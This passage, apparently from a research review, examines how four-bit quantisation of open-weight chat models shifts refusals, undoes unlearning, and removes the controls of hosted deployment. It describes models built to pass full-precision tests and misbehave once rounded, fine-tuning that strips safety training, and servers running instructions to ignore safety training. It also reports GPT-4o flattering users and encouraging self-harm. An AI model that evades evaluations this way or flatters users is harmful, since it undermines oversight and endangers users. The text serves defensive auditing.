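Only two of these shifts are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The four-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts less often than the original: only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the four-bit copy complied on 13. The eight-bit Llama-3.2-3B did not differ significantly from the original.

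Small tests can mislead, as the results for Qwen3-4B show. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its four-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original, a difference that was highly significant when considered alone. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction.

Llama's four-bit copy complied with fewer harmful requests, but it was no better than the original at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against 9.5% for the original, and refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Qwen3-4B's copy refused fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style requests than its original, 12.4% against 21.0%. Kaya had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are less certain than the main results.

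A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either. MXFP4 damaged text prediction the most of the builds Kaya tested in all three models. But it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations after a forced start by only 0.7 points, while three less damaging integer formats raised it by 4.1 to 8.0 points.

### Mirrored, shuffled, random and scaled errors

Any disturbance as large as four-bit rounding might weaken safety training, or the effect might depend on which weights move up and which move down. To find out, Kaya disturbed the weights by the same amount in other patterns and tested whether refusals changed in the same way.

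In the earlier example, rounding turned the weight −0.12 into −0.11, an error of +0.01. The other versions treat that error as follows:

- The mirrored version subtracts it, which gives −0.13.
- The shuffled versions exchange errors within each group of 64 weights, so this weight gets the error of another.
- The random versions replace the errors with bell-curve noise of the same overall size in each row.
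- The scaled versions use half the error or twice the error, which gives −0.115 or −0.10.

All of these versions store their weights in 16 bits, so they save no memory and are useful only as experiments. Kaya tested them in the two cases where rounding had caused a significant shift:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real four-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
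| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random versions moved each model in both directions, averaging +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. If any disturbance of this size had the same effect, these versions should have moved each model in the same direction as the real build.

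The mirrored version provides a second check, because adding the errors and subtracting them should do about the same general damage. Each shift therefore has two parts:

- part that reverses with the errors = (real − mirrored) / 2
- part that does not = (real + mirrored) / 2

The two parts of the shift are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. General damage would show up in the second part, which is smaller in both models. The shifts also grew roughly in proportion to the error, as expected if the specific pattern of errors pushes the model in a particular direction.

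The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen, because Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. Shuffling within groups leaves the large errors in the same parts of the model, so their location may matter as well as their signs. Also, six shuffled and random versions are enough to give only a rough idea of what an arbitrary disturbance would do.

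Different quantisation methods produced different shifts even at the same number of bits, which suggests that the specific errors each method introduces matter. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations by 4.8 points, close to the effect of plain rounding, but did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B's compliance. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model, although a plain format with the same 5.0 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour.

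Perplexity would not have revealed these effects. With half the real rounding error applied, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on the original's own replies rose by only about 0.5%, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Internal measurements were little more informative. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal, and the real rounding error shifted both models along it in the expected way. However, some versions whose behaviour stayed the same shifted in that way too. Kadadekar likewise found this direction almost intact in every quantised build examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

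These experiments cover three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, so they can't establish what four-bit rounding does to chat models in general. The Q4_K_M builds were made without an importance matrix. The software mostly chose the most probable token, whereas most people's software samples at random. The free-start results rely on automated judges. A second judge, Llama Guard, also found a drop for Llama-3.2-3B, of 7.2 points.

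For the forced start, Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled 800 replies without knowing which build had produced them. These labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points, with an error range of 6 to 33, compared with 6.2 points from the judge's labels. The two figures differ largely because replies were cut off after 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to do so only if the harmful content itself appeared. The direction of the shift is therefore better established than its size.

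### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B, with very different results. Kadadekar's AWQ build had a refusal rate 22.7 percentage points below the baseline, and the GPTQ build's was 20.9 points below. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant change, and the GPTQ build complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the builds, so each result could be right for the builds it came from. Kaya's results are better evidence about the effect of rounding, because Kaya ran the original model and both builds in the same program with the same template.

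Sampling can also have a larger effect than precision. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models with 7 to 12 billion weights 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Each model refused in some runs and complied in others on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Auditors who sample one reply per prompt from each build will attribute many such changes to rounding unless they repeat the test.

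Taking the worst of many replies raises the measured risk even more. If each reply independently has a 0.3% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 49 is harmful is 1 − 0.997^49, or about 14%. A model can be almost perfectly safe in a test with one reply per prompt but fail often when a user keeps trying. Either test is legitimate, but an audit has to apply the same one to the original and the four-bit copy.

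Disagreement may also come from the attention cache, which some programs compress and others don't. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the effect of compression on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a compressed cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They found no number of bits that was safe for every model.

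The audits all show that good text quality or low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a copy still refuses. Most also find that eight-bit weights preserve refusals well, with Chen and colleagues' results the main exception, and that the risk grows below four bits. Neither the number of bits nor the name of the method reliably predicts whether a four-bit copy will refuse more or less than the original. In the best-controlled comparisons, refusals in English mostly changed by less than about 10 points, and some copies refused more.

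Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights. Larger models generally lose less accuracy from rounding, and *MOMAT*'s result for 13 billion weights suggests that they may also lose fewer of their refusals. That is a weak basis for judging a four-bit Qwen3.8-27B, which needs its own test against the 16-bit original.

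## Safety work that rounding can undo, and how to preserve it

Four-bit rounding usually leaves most of a chat model's refusals in place. It can do far more damage to unlearning, which edits a trained model so that it no longer produces selected information, such as private details, copyrighted text or instructions for dangerous work. An unlearned model can pass its tests at 16 bits while its four-bit copy reproduces the text that unlearning was meant to remove.

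### How unlearning works

The surest way to make a model forget something is to train it again without that material, but this costs too much for a large model. Unlearning aims for the same result by adjusting the finished weights. The developer collects a forget set, which is text the model should no longer know, and a retain set, which is text it should still know. Further training then minimises

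forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high when the model still reproduces the forget set, and the retain loss is high when the model gets worse on the retain set. α sets the balance between the two losses.

One common forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the correct next token less probable. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. Both methods tend to ruin the model without a retain loss, so developers add one and also adjust the weights in very small steps, both of which keep the weights close to their original values.

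### Why rounding can erase the edit

Suppose the available four-bit values are multiples of 0.05, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.212 to 0.205. Both numbers round to 0.20, so four-bit rounding erases the change. Eight-bit steps are about 17 times finer, so the two numbers round to about 0.212 and 0.206, which preserves most of the change.

A small change can still alter the stored value if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. A move from 0.230 to 0.223 crosses the boundary at 0.225, so the stored value drops from 0.25 to 0.20. For a weight at a random position, the chance of crossing a boundary is the size of the change divided by the step, here 0.007 / 0.05, or 14%.

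Real unlearning edits are much smaller than this. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared a Llama 2 7B model before and after unlearning. Unlearning changed the weights by an average of 0.00003 and left 83% of them unchanged. More than 99.9% of the weights kept the same four-bit value. The rounding step was very wide, at 0.268, because they did not divide the weights into short groups. But even with a step of 0.01, an average change of that size would alter only about 0.3% of the stored values.

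### Forgotten novels that came back

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone and with each of two retain losses. One retain loss continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other keeps the model's probabilities on that set close to the original model's.

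They gave each model the start of a passage from the novels and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 100. They also asked each model about related material it should still know. The table shows the passage scores at each precision and the retained-knowledge scores before rounding.

| Version | Full precision | Eight bits | Four bits | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
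| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, matching probabilities | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, matching probabilities | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 |

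Gradient ascent alone held up at four bits only because it had erased all of the model's knowledge. For the methods with a retain loss, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits. The four-bit figure appears to use the original model, quantised to four bits, as its baseline. For example, gradient ascent with matched probabilities left a score of 75.6, which is 89% of the baseline's 85.3.

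Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. The same model's score for retained knowledge rose from 33.7 to 51.3 at four bits, about the same as the 50.5 of the four-bit copy made before unlearning. We would expect this if rounding had returned most weights to their old values. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ brought back nearly as much of the forgotten text as round-to-nearest did. Both methods choose roundings that preserve the model's output on general text, so they are not designed to preserve the edit.

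Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, SURE, which takes larger steps but changes only the parts of the model most involved in producing the forget set. With SURE, the four-bit passage score for NPO with training on the retain set fell from 66.0 to 0.0, but retained knowledge also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With one version of gradient ascent, the model's score on a trivia test dropped from 6.7 to zero before any rounding. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

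### Whether newer unlearning methods survive rounding

Several methods concentrate the edit so that more of the changed weights round to a different four-bit value. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the model and trains small adapters like those in QLoRA. On the Harry Potter test, this raised one NPO method's retained-knowledge score at four bits from 50.2 to 58.1. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers and measures the share of changed weights that end up with a different four-bit value. In Llama 3.2 1B, more of these edits survived rounding than when the changes were spread over the whole model.

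Mishra and Mehreen instead train the model until its output scores on the forget set differ from the original's by at least half a rounding step. They argue that this guarantees weight changes large enough to survive rounding, but that doesn't follow, because thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in ordinary unlearning. Their method may still help in practice, but like any other, it needs to be tested at four bits.

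*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead attributes the failures to sharp directions, along which a slight change to the weights is enough to bring the knowledge back. If so, rounding error can undo the forgetting even when the edit crosses many rounding boundaries. The paper's method therefore searches for weights at which forgetting is less sensitive to small errors.

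Some newer unlearning methods do well in four-bit tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that rounding raised its model's score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a four-bit model trained without those articles. *KUDA* (2026) finds that a model made to unlearn hazardous knowledge did not regain it at eight or four bits, though the four-bit copy lost some general ability.

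Khan and Sohel (2026) are more pessimistic in *DurableUn*, concluding that no method combines forgetting, usefulness and resistance to four-bit rounding. They tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using 400 questions about invented authors. Four methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions to between 0.8% and 3.7% at 16 bits, but simulated four-bit rounding raised it to between 5.1% and 26.2%. Khan and Sohel's own method kept it at 4.4%, but accuracy on the questions the model should still answer fell to 4.5%, compared with about 52% after gradient ascent.

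Their results don't fully support this conclusion. One of three runs of SalUn, an existing method, stayed below their 5% limit at every precision, and SalUn's accuracy on the retained questions averaged 58%. The effect also depends on how the model is stored. Khan and Sohel rounded models that still had separate adapters. When they merged the adapters into the weights before rounding to NF4, the forgotten answers did not return.

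Their eight-bit results look faulty. Accuracy on the questions the models were meant to forget was 0% for all seven methods, including three that had failed to remove the knowledge and left models scoring 55% to 64% at both 16 and four bits. Eight-bit rounding can't plausibly erase knowledge that survives four-bit rounding, so those eight-bit models were probably broken. Zhang and colleagues' figures are better evidence that unlearning survives eight-bit rounding.

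### Why refusals mostly survive

Safety training also makes fairly small changes to a model that can already answer harmful requests. Rounding to four bits usually doesn't erase those changes, as Al Hakim and colleagues' results in English showed. If it did, the chat model would behave like its base model and answer such requests.

Part of the reason may be the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the initial training of Llama 3 8B. Safety training probably uses a rate between the two, and it is usually part of a long stage that also teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Unlike in unlearning, developers don't try to keep the model as close as possible to its base version during this stage.

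Rounding also tends to preserve behaviours that depend on the combined effect of many weights better than those that depend on exact adjustments. If training raises a thousand weights by a tenth of a rounding step each, about a hundred of them cross a boundary and rise by a full step, so the total change is about the same. But if only one weight in several thousand crosses a boundary, too little of the edit may remain to reproduce its effect.

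Refusal also seems to be spread over many layers. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) decoded activations from inside Llama 2 7B Chat directly into text, skipping the later layers. From about layer 20 of 32 onwards, nearly all replies to harmful requests contained refusal phrases. An error in one layer may therefore matter little if the others still point towards a refusal.

A test with harsher rounding suggests that quantised models don't simply revert to their base versions. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rounded both weights and activations to four bits. On SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3 and the chat version 62.6. Plain rounding cut the chat version's score to 37.5, well below the base model's, and raised its perplexity from 7 to 118, so it had damaged the model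 as a whole. Better methods kept the score between 51.6 and 57.5, losing some of the gain from chat training. However, SafetyBench tests knowledge of what is safe rather than refusal itself.

None of these experiments directly compares how far unlearning and safety training move the weights, so the explanation is tentative. It suggests that small, late corrections are most at risk. If a developer finds a dangerous answer after release and fixes it with brief training, rounding could erase the fix while leaving older refusals in place.

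### Models prepared to change when rounded

A publisher can also deliberately prepare a model to pass tests at full precision and misbehave once someone rounds it. A clean result for the 16-bit original therefore doesn't guarantee that its rounded copies will behave well, even if the tests were thorough and the file is the one the publisher tested.

Whoever makes or distributes a build has to test it in the format people will use. A model library that checks only the 16-bit upload would miss problems that rounding introduces. Someone who rounds a model at home may be the only person who can test the result. Eight-bit builds need testing too, because the known attacks also work at that precision.

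*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) proposes a repair for users who have the full-precision model but don't know whether anyone has tampered with it. The method runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts, gives each layer's inputs to both the original and rounded versions of that layer, and records how the outputs differ. It then finds the main directions of these differences and builds an adapter that restores the original output along them. The repair needs no harmful examples or further training.

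Seo and colleagues tested three attacks on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, in one eight-bit and two four-bit formats, and averaged the results for each model and attack over the formats. Without a defence, the quantised models complied with 78% to 92% of harmful requests. The full repair reduced this to at most 4.4%, and a smaller repair that restores only 32 directions per layer reduced it to at most 9.8%. The full repair also raised MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.2 points, because it also corrects some ordinary rounding error. It was less effective against one attack that makes a model refuse harmless requests. The smallest model still refused 11.3% of them, down from 39.6%.

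A fourth, different kind of attack succeeded 68.2% of the time. Two older defences left the rate at 58.7% and 69.4%. ReQOR's full repair lowered it to 0.3%, and its smaller repair lowered it to 6.9%. These tests included a model with 7 billion weights.

The full repair is impractical for most home users because it increased average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, about as much as the 16-bit originals would need. The smaller repair is more useful because it needed only 2.90 GiB. Both repairs require the full-precision model, which people who download a finished four-bit file don't have. Seo and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and design around it.

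### Keeping refusals during compression

Other methods address accidental damage to refusals. Chen and colleagues' Q-resafe retrains part of a quantised copy, and Al Hakim and colleagues leave some weights unrounded. Wee and colleagues change what the quantising program is set to preserve. Tan and colleagues use quantisation to restore refusals that a model has lost through fine-tuning. The table gives a main result for each.

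| Method | Models tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | Attack success on four-bit Llama: 42.2% → 1.8% | 1.2 hours on a graphics chip |
| Critical-weight protection | Three models, 7 to 8 billion weights | Safe replies in Korean, Llama 3.1 8B: 9.6% → 66.1% | 60% of weights stay at 16 bits |
| Contrastive alignment loss | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, up to 13 billion weights | SafetyBench, Llama 3.1 8B: 57.5 → 60.1 | About 26 minutes instead of 22 |
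| Q-realign | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Harmful replies after fine-tuning, Llama: 44.2% → 8.7% | 1.4 hours on a graphics chip |

**Q-resafe** gives the same prompts to the original model and the quantised copy. It treats the original's reply as the better one and trains the copy with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Q-resafe changes only the weights it scores as most important for safety, and it updates this selection during training.

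By default, Q-resafe selects 60% of the weights to change. When it selected only 20%, the attack success rate was still 13.9%, so the results don't support the idea that safety depends on a small share of the weights. Changing all the weights lowered the rate to 1.6%, hardly better than the default, but took 2.1 hours, so the main advantage of selecting weights is speed. Ordinary preference training also worked about as well as Q-resafe but took three to eight times as long.

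The starting rate of 42.2% matches that of the QLoRA copy, which had lost most of its safety through further training, so the repair is also less relevant to ordinary rounding than it appears. For AWQ copies, Chen and colleagues used a variant that keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. With this variant, the four-bit copies' attack success rates were within 1.3 percentage points of the originals' at matching sampling settings. It needs no training, but the protected weights take up as much memory as before.

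**Critical-weight protection** also relies on unrounded weights. Al Hakim and colleagues measure how strongly each weight affects safety and social bias, subtract its effect on general text, keep the highest-scoring 60% at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. The file averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight before counting the scales. An eight-bit copy would be smaller, and those they tested mostly stayed close to the originals. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. When they did this with Llama, attacks succeeded less often than on the original model in two tests, but accuracy on SafetyBench fell by 2.7 points.

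The gains in Korean and Arabic are suspiciously large. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 15.2% of the Korean requests and 31.9% of the Arabic ones, while the protected copy did so for 66.1% and 89.1%. Keeping weights unchanged should bring a copy closer to its original, so it doesn't explain why this copy was so much safer than the original. Rounding errors could have made it safer by chance, but a difference in how the researchers ran the models seems more likely. The English gains are smaller. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 9.7% for the original, 9.0% for plain AWQ and 7.3% for the protected copy.

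**Contrastive alignment loss** compares the quantised model with both the chat model and its base version:

loss = difference from the chat model − α × difference from the base model

The program adjusts scales and rotations, like those in SpinQuant, to minimise this loss. A small loss means the copy resembles the chat model and differs from the base model. If a harmful request makes the base model likely to begin "Sure" and the chat model likely to begin "Sorry", the second term penalises the copy for moving back towards "Sure". This term covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. Without that restriction, perplexity rose into the tens of thousands when α was 1.

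With α set to 0.75, Wee and colleagues recovered about half of the SafetyBench points that the best rival method had lost on Llama 3.1 8B, while perplexity rose from 8.29 to 8.41. The gain was smaller for Llama 2 7B (48.9 to 49.7) and Qwen2 7B (66.5 to 66.8). The method needs the base model, which developers don't always publish. They tested it only with four-bit activations, so it isn't clear how much it would help the usual home setup, which rounds only the weights.

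**Q-realign** repairs safety damage caused by fine-tuning rather than by rounding. Tan and colleagues train a simple classifier for each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When they quantise the fine-tuned model, they choose settings that keep its activations for harmless requests almost unchanged and move those for harmful requests back to the side that the classifier labels harmful.

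For the result in the table, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With the same proportion, the rate of harmful replies fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by about half a point. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090. But the main tests stored weights and activations in eight bits, so they don't show that the method works with four bits.

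Before using any of these methods, a publisher could test another four-bit format, such as Q4_K_M, which did not cause the significant shifts that plain rounding did in Kaya's experiments. A repair is worthwhile only if the build needs one, and the repaired build still has to pass the same tests as the original.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Rounding can't restore knowledge that a model never had. In the last row of Zhang and colleagues' table, a model trained without the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at four bits, while most of the unlearned models with a retain loss rose to 66 or more. Developers can apply this on a large scale by filtering dangerous subjects out of the text for initial training.

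Filtering also makes it harder to put the knowledge back deliberately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after training. By contrast, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

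Bengio and colleagues also describe the limits of filtering training data. The datasets are so large that developers can't be sure of finding every dangerous passage. Filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It can also remove useful abilities, since programmers and people who attack computer systems use the same coding skills.

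A developer has to decide what to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so filtering can't fix a model that is already public. It also can't do much about fraud or harassment, which require ordinary writing skills more than specialist knowledge. And a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

### Users who change the weights

All of these methods help a publisher who wants the four-bit copy to be as safe as the original, but they can't stop a user who wants a less safe model. Someone with the weights can remove ReQOR's adapter, retrain a model repaired with Q-resafe, or ignore the repaired build and quantise the original with a standard tool. Anyone who makes their own build can also undo most of the safety training with ten example conversations, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama while quantising it. Filtering makes such changes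 harder, but *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the remaining risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people the developer can't control.

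## Which controls remain when the model runs on the user's machine

A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. A company that hosts the model also has controls in its software, its records and its power over user accounts. Some of these controls are lost when the developer publishes the weights and others when a user runs the model at home, but rounding the weights to 4 bits removes almost none of them.

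### What a hosted service can do

Requests to a hosted model and its replies both pass through the provider's software, so the provider can filter both, usually with a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text. The provider can also log conversations and compare them across accounts. One request for a letter in the style of a bank is unremarkable, but thirty accounts that each request hundreds of such letters look like a fraud, and the provider can suspend them all.

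A hosted service can add a second safeguard to catch some of the harmful requests that the first one misses. If safety training stops 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through, compared with 10% without the filter. Real safeguards do worse because a well-disguised request may get past both. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries at prompt injection, which uses specially written text to get around a model's safeguards, succeed about half the time.

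The provider of a hosted model can also correct a fault for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on this point. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

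Finally, a provider can mark the model's output. In one common method for text, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the mark, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would be favoured tokens, and the chance of finding 130 or more is below 1 in 50,000. Rewording the text weakens the mark, and Bengio and colleagues note that people can also forge such marks.

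The table shows what happens to each control at each step.

| Control | After the developer publishes the weights | When a user runs the model locally | When someone rounds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and replies | Each host decides whether to filter | Only if the user installs a filter | No change |
| Keep logs | Each host keeps its own | Any logs stay on the user's machine | No change |
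| Spot patterns across accounts | Each host sees only its own customers | Lost | No change |
| Suspend users | A suspended user can go to another host | Lost | No change |
| Correct a fault for everyone | Old copies stay in use | Only if the user downloads the new version | Someone must make a new build, and rounding may undo a small fix |
| Withdraw the model | Existing copies remain | Lost | No change, but there are more files to find |
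| Mark the output | Each host decides whether to mark | Only if the user's software adds the mark | No change to marks added by software |

Publishing the weights ends the developer's exclusive control, because anyone who dislikes the developer's rules can use the same model elsewhere. A company that hosts the model can still filter and log requests and suspend accounts, and it can usually be identified and held legally and financially responsible. A user who runs the model locally doesn't go through a host, so these controls no longer apply.

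A developer could try to train a mark into the weights so that it appears whatever software runs the model. Users can remove such marks by fine-tuning or editing the weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The mark would also need retesting after rounding, for the same reason that refusals do.

### Who has tested the file

Usually, a model's developer tests and publishes the 16-bit original, someone else makes the four-bit build, a platform such as Hugging Face or Ollama's library hosts it, and a user downloads and runs it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three organisations that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads. One of them mainly serves image generation, so the figure for chat models may differ.

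Popular models have several such intermediaries. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model under the same quantisation label, and in 98.1% of those cases they shared no identical file. A test of one publisher's Q4_K_M file therefore almost never covers the exact file that another publisher's users have.

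A digital signature can't prove that a four-bit file is a faithful copy of the original model. The developer can sign the original, which proves that nobody has altered it since, but that signature doesn't cover the four-bit file. Whoever made the four-bit file can sign it too, which proves who published it. To check that the copy is faithful, an outsider has to repeat the quantisation and see whether the result is identical.

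Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections to see whether their publishers disclose enough for such a check. For 148, outsiders could obtain both the full-precision weights and any importance matrix. But only 19 model cards (the models' description pages) named the llama.cpp release used to make the files. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, so none of the 198 collections was fully verifiable by this standard.

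The compiler matters because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. When llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a group of weights, this difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally good scales it picks. The effect on quality is negligible. In one test, perplexity was 10.750 with merging turned off and 10.744 with it on. But an outsider who gets a slightly different file can't immediately tell whether the compiler or tampering caused the difference.

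Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen collections whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of information. Following the model cards alone, they matched one eight-bit file and none of the four Q4_K_M files. The Q4_K_M label was incomplete because the publisher had stored some matrices in three of the models at higher precision than the standard recipe does. Once they copied those choices from the files and used the right compiler setting, they matched seven of the eight exactly. Publishers could therefore make most new builds verifiable by recording a few more details.

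Even an exact match doesn't show that a build works. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran short programming tests on 305 builds in Ollama's official library. Seven of them, all two- or three-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights, solved at most 6 of 164 problems. Less compressed builds of the same models did far better. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same tensors, so those five files were faithful copies that didn't work. Adding an importance matrix restored at least part of the ability in four of the five.

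None of the library's four-bit builds failed in this way, but another publisher's four-bit build of a 6.7-billion-weight coding model had a different fault, a missing chat template. It solved 18 of the 164 problems without the template and 101 with it. A user who judged the model by that file would probably have blamed the low score on the rounding.

Patodiya's screening test takes about 30 seconds per build, so time does not explain why none of the registries in the study documented a similar test. The five rebuilt files were still in the library, unchanged, two months after the first test. The screening test covers only Python programming, so a build could pass it and still have lost some of its refusals. Testing refusals takes longer because someone has to run the original for comparison.

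### What outsiders can still measure

No provider keeps records of local use, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, the most complete of which is the number of downloads. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's own logs, which cover 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, and counted each user at most once per model per day. Among the most popular models, the quantised share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

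Download counts, however, don't reliably measure use. Automated software tests still repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. One downloaded file can serve an office for years, and its owner can pass it on by USB stick. Downloads from other libraries, such as Ollama's, don't appear in these logs. Quantised models are also hard to count. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that Hugging Face has no single label for them, so researchers have to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

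Internet scans measure running models more directly. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to other machines, and the official set-up for Docker, a tool for packaging software, does so by default. Ollama has no built-in password, so unless a firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can find the server and list its models.

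| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the scan | 293 days | 365 days, to February 2026 |
| Exposed Ollama servers or addresses | 175,108 | 152,137 |
| Seen only once, or on only one day | 36% | 26.4% |

The first column comes from *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group. The Hacker News (2026) covered the report in January 2026. The second column comes from *Ollama in the Wild*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026). Both totals are much higher than the number of servers open at any one time. On the last day of their study, Xu and colleagues found 16,059 open servers, about 50% more than a year earlier.

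SentinelLABS also found that 72% of the quantisations it saw were four-bit and 19% were 16-bit. One four-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of the servers. This is good evidence that people who run models themselves mostly run four-bit copies. At least 201 servers, about 0.1%, had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is probably higher, because many servers' instructions aren't visible and the scan didn't record users' requests.

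These servers are a poor sample of home users. A scan can't detect people who keep Ollama's default settings or run a model offline. Many of the exposed servers aren't in homes either. Xu and colleagues could find registered names for only 43% of the addresses, and 57% of those names pointed to cloud or hosting companies. Both studies also looked only for Ollama. Patodiya cites a broader scan that found more than 320,000 exposed services of this kind, fewer than half of them running Ollama.

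The scans provide rare evidence of how far corrections spread. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions of Ollama with one of five known security flaws. By the end of the study, between 0.4% and 2.9% had installed a corrected version, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some of the missing owners may have updated and moved to a new address, so the real update rate is probably higher. The flaws were in Ollama rather than in a model, but someone who leaves a dangerous security flaw open for months is unlikely to replace a model because its developer has improved its refusals.

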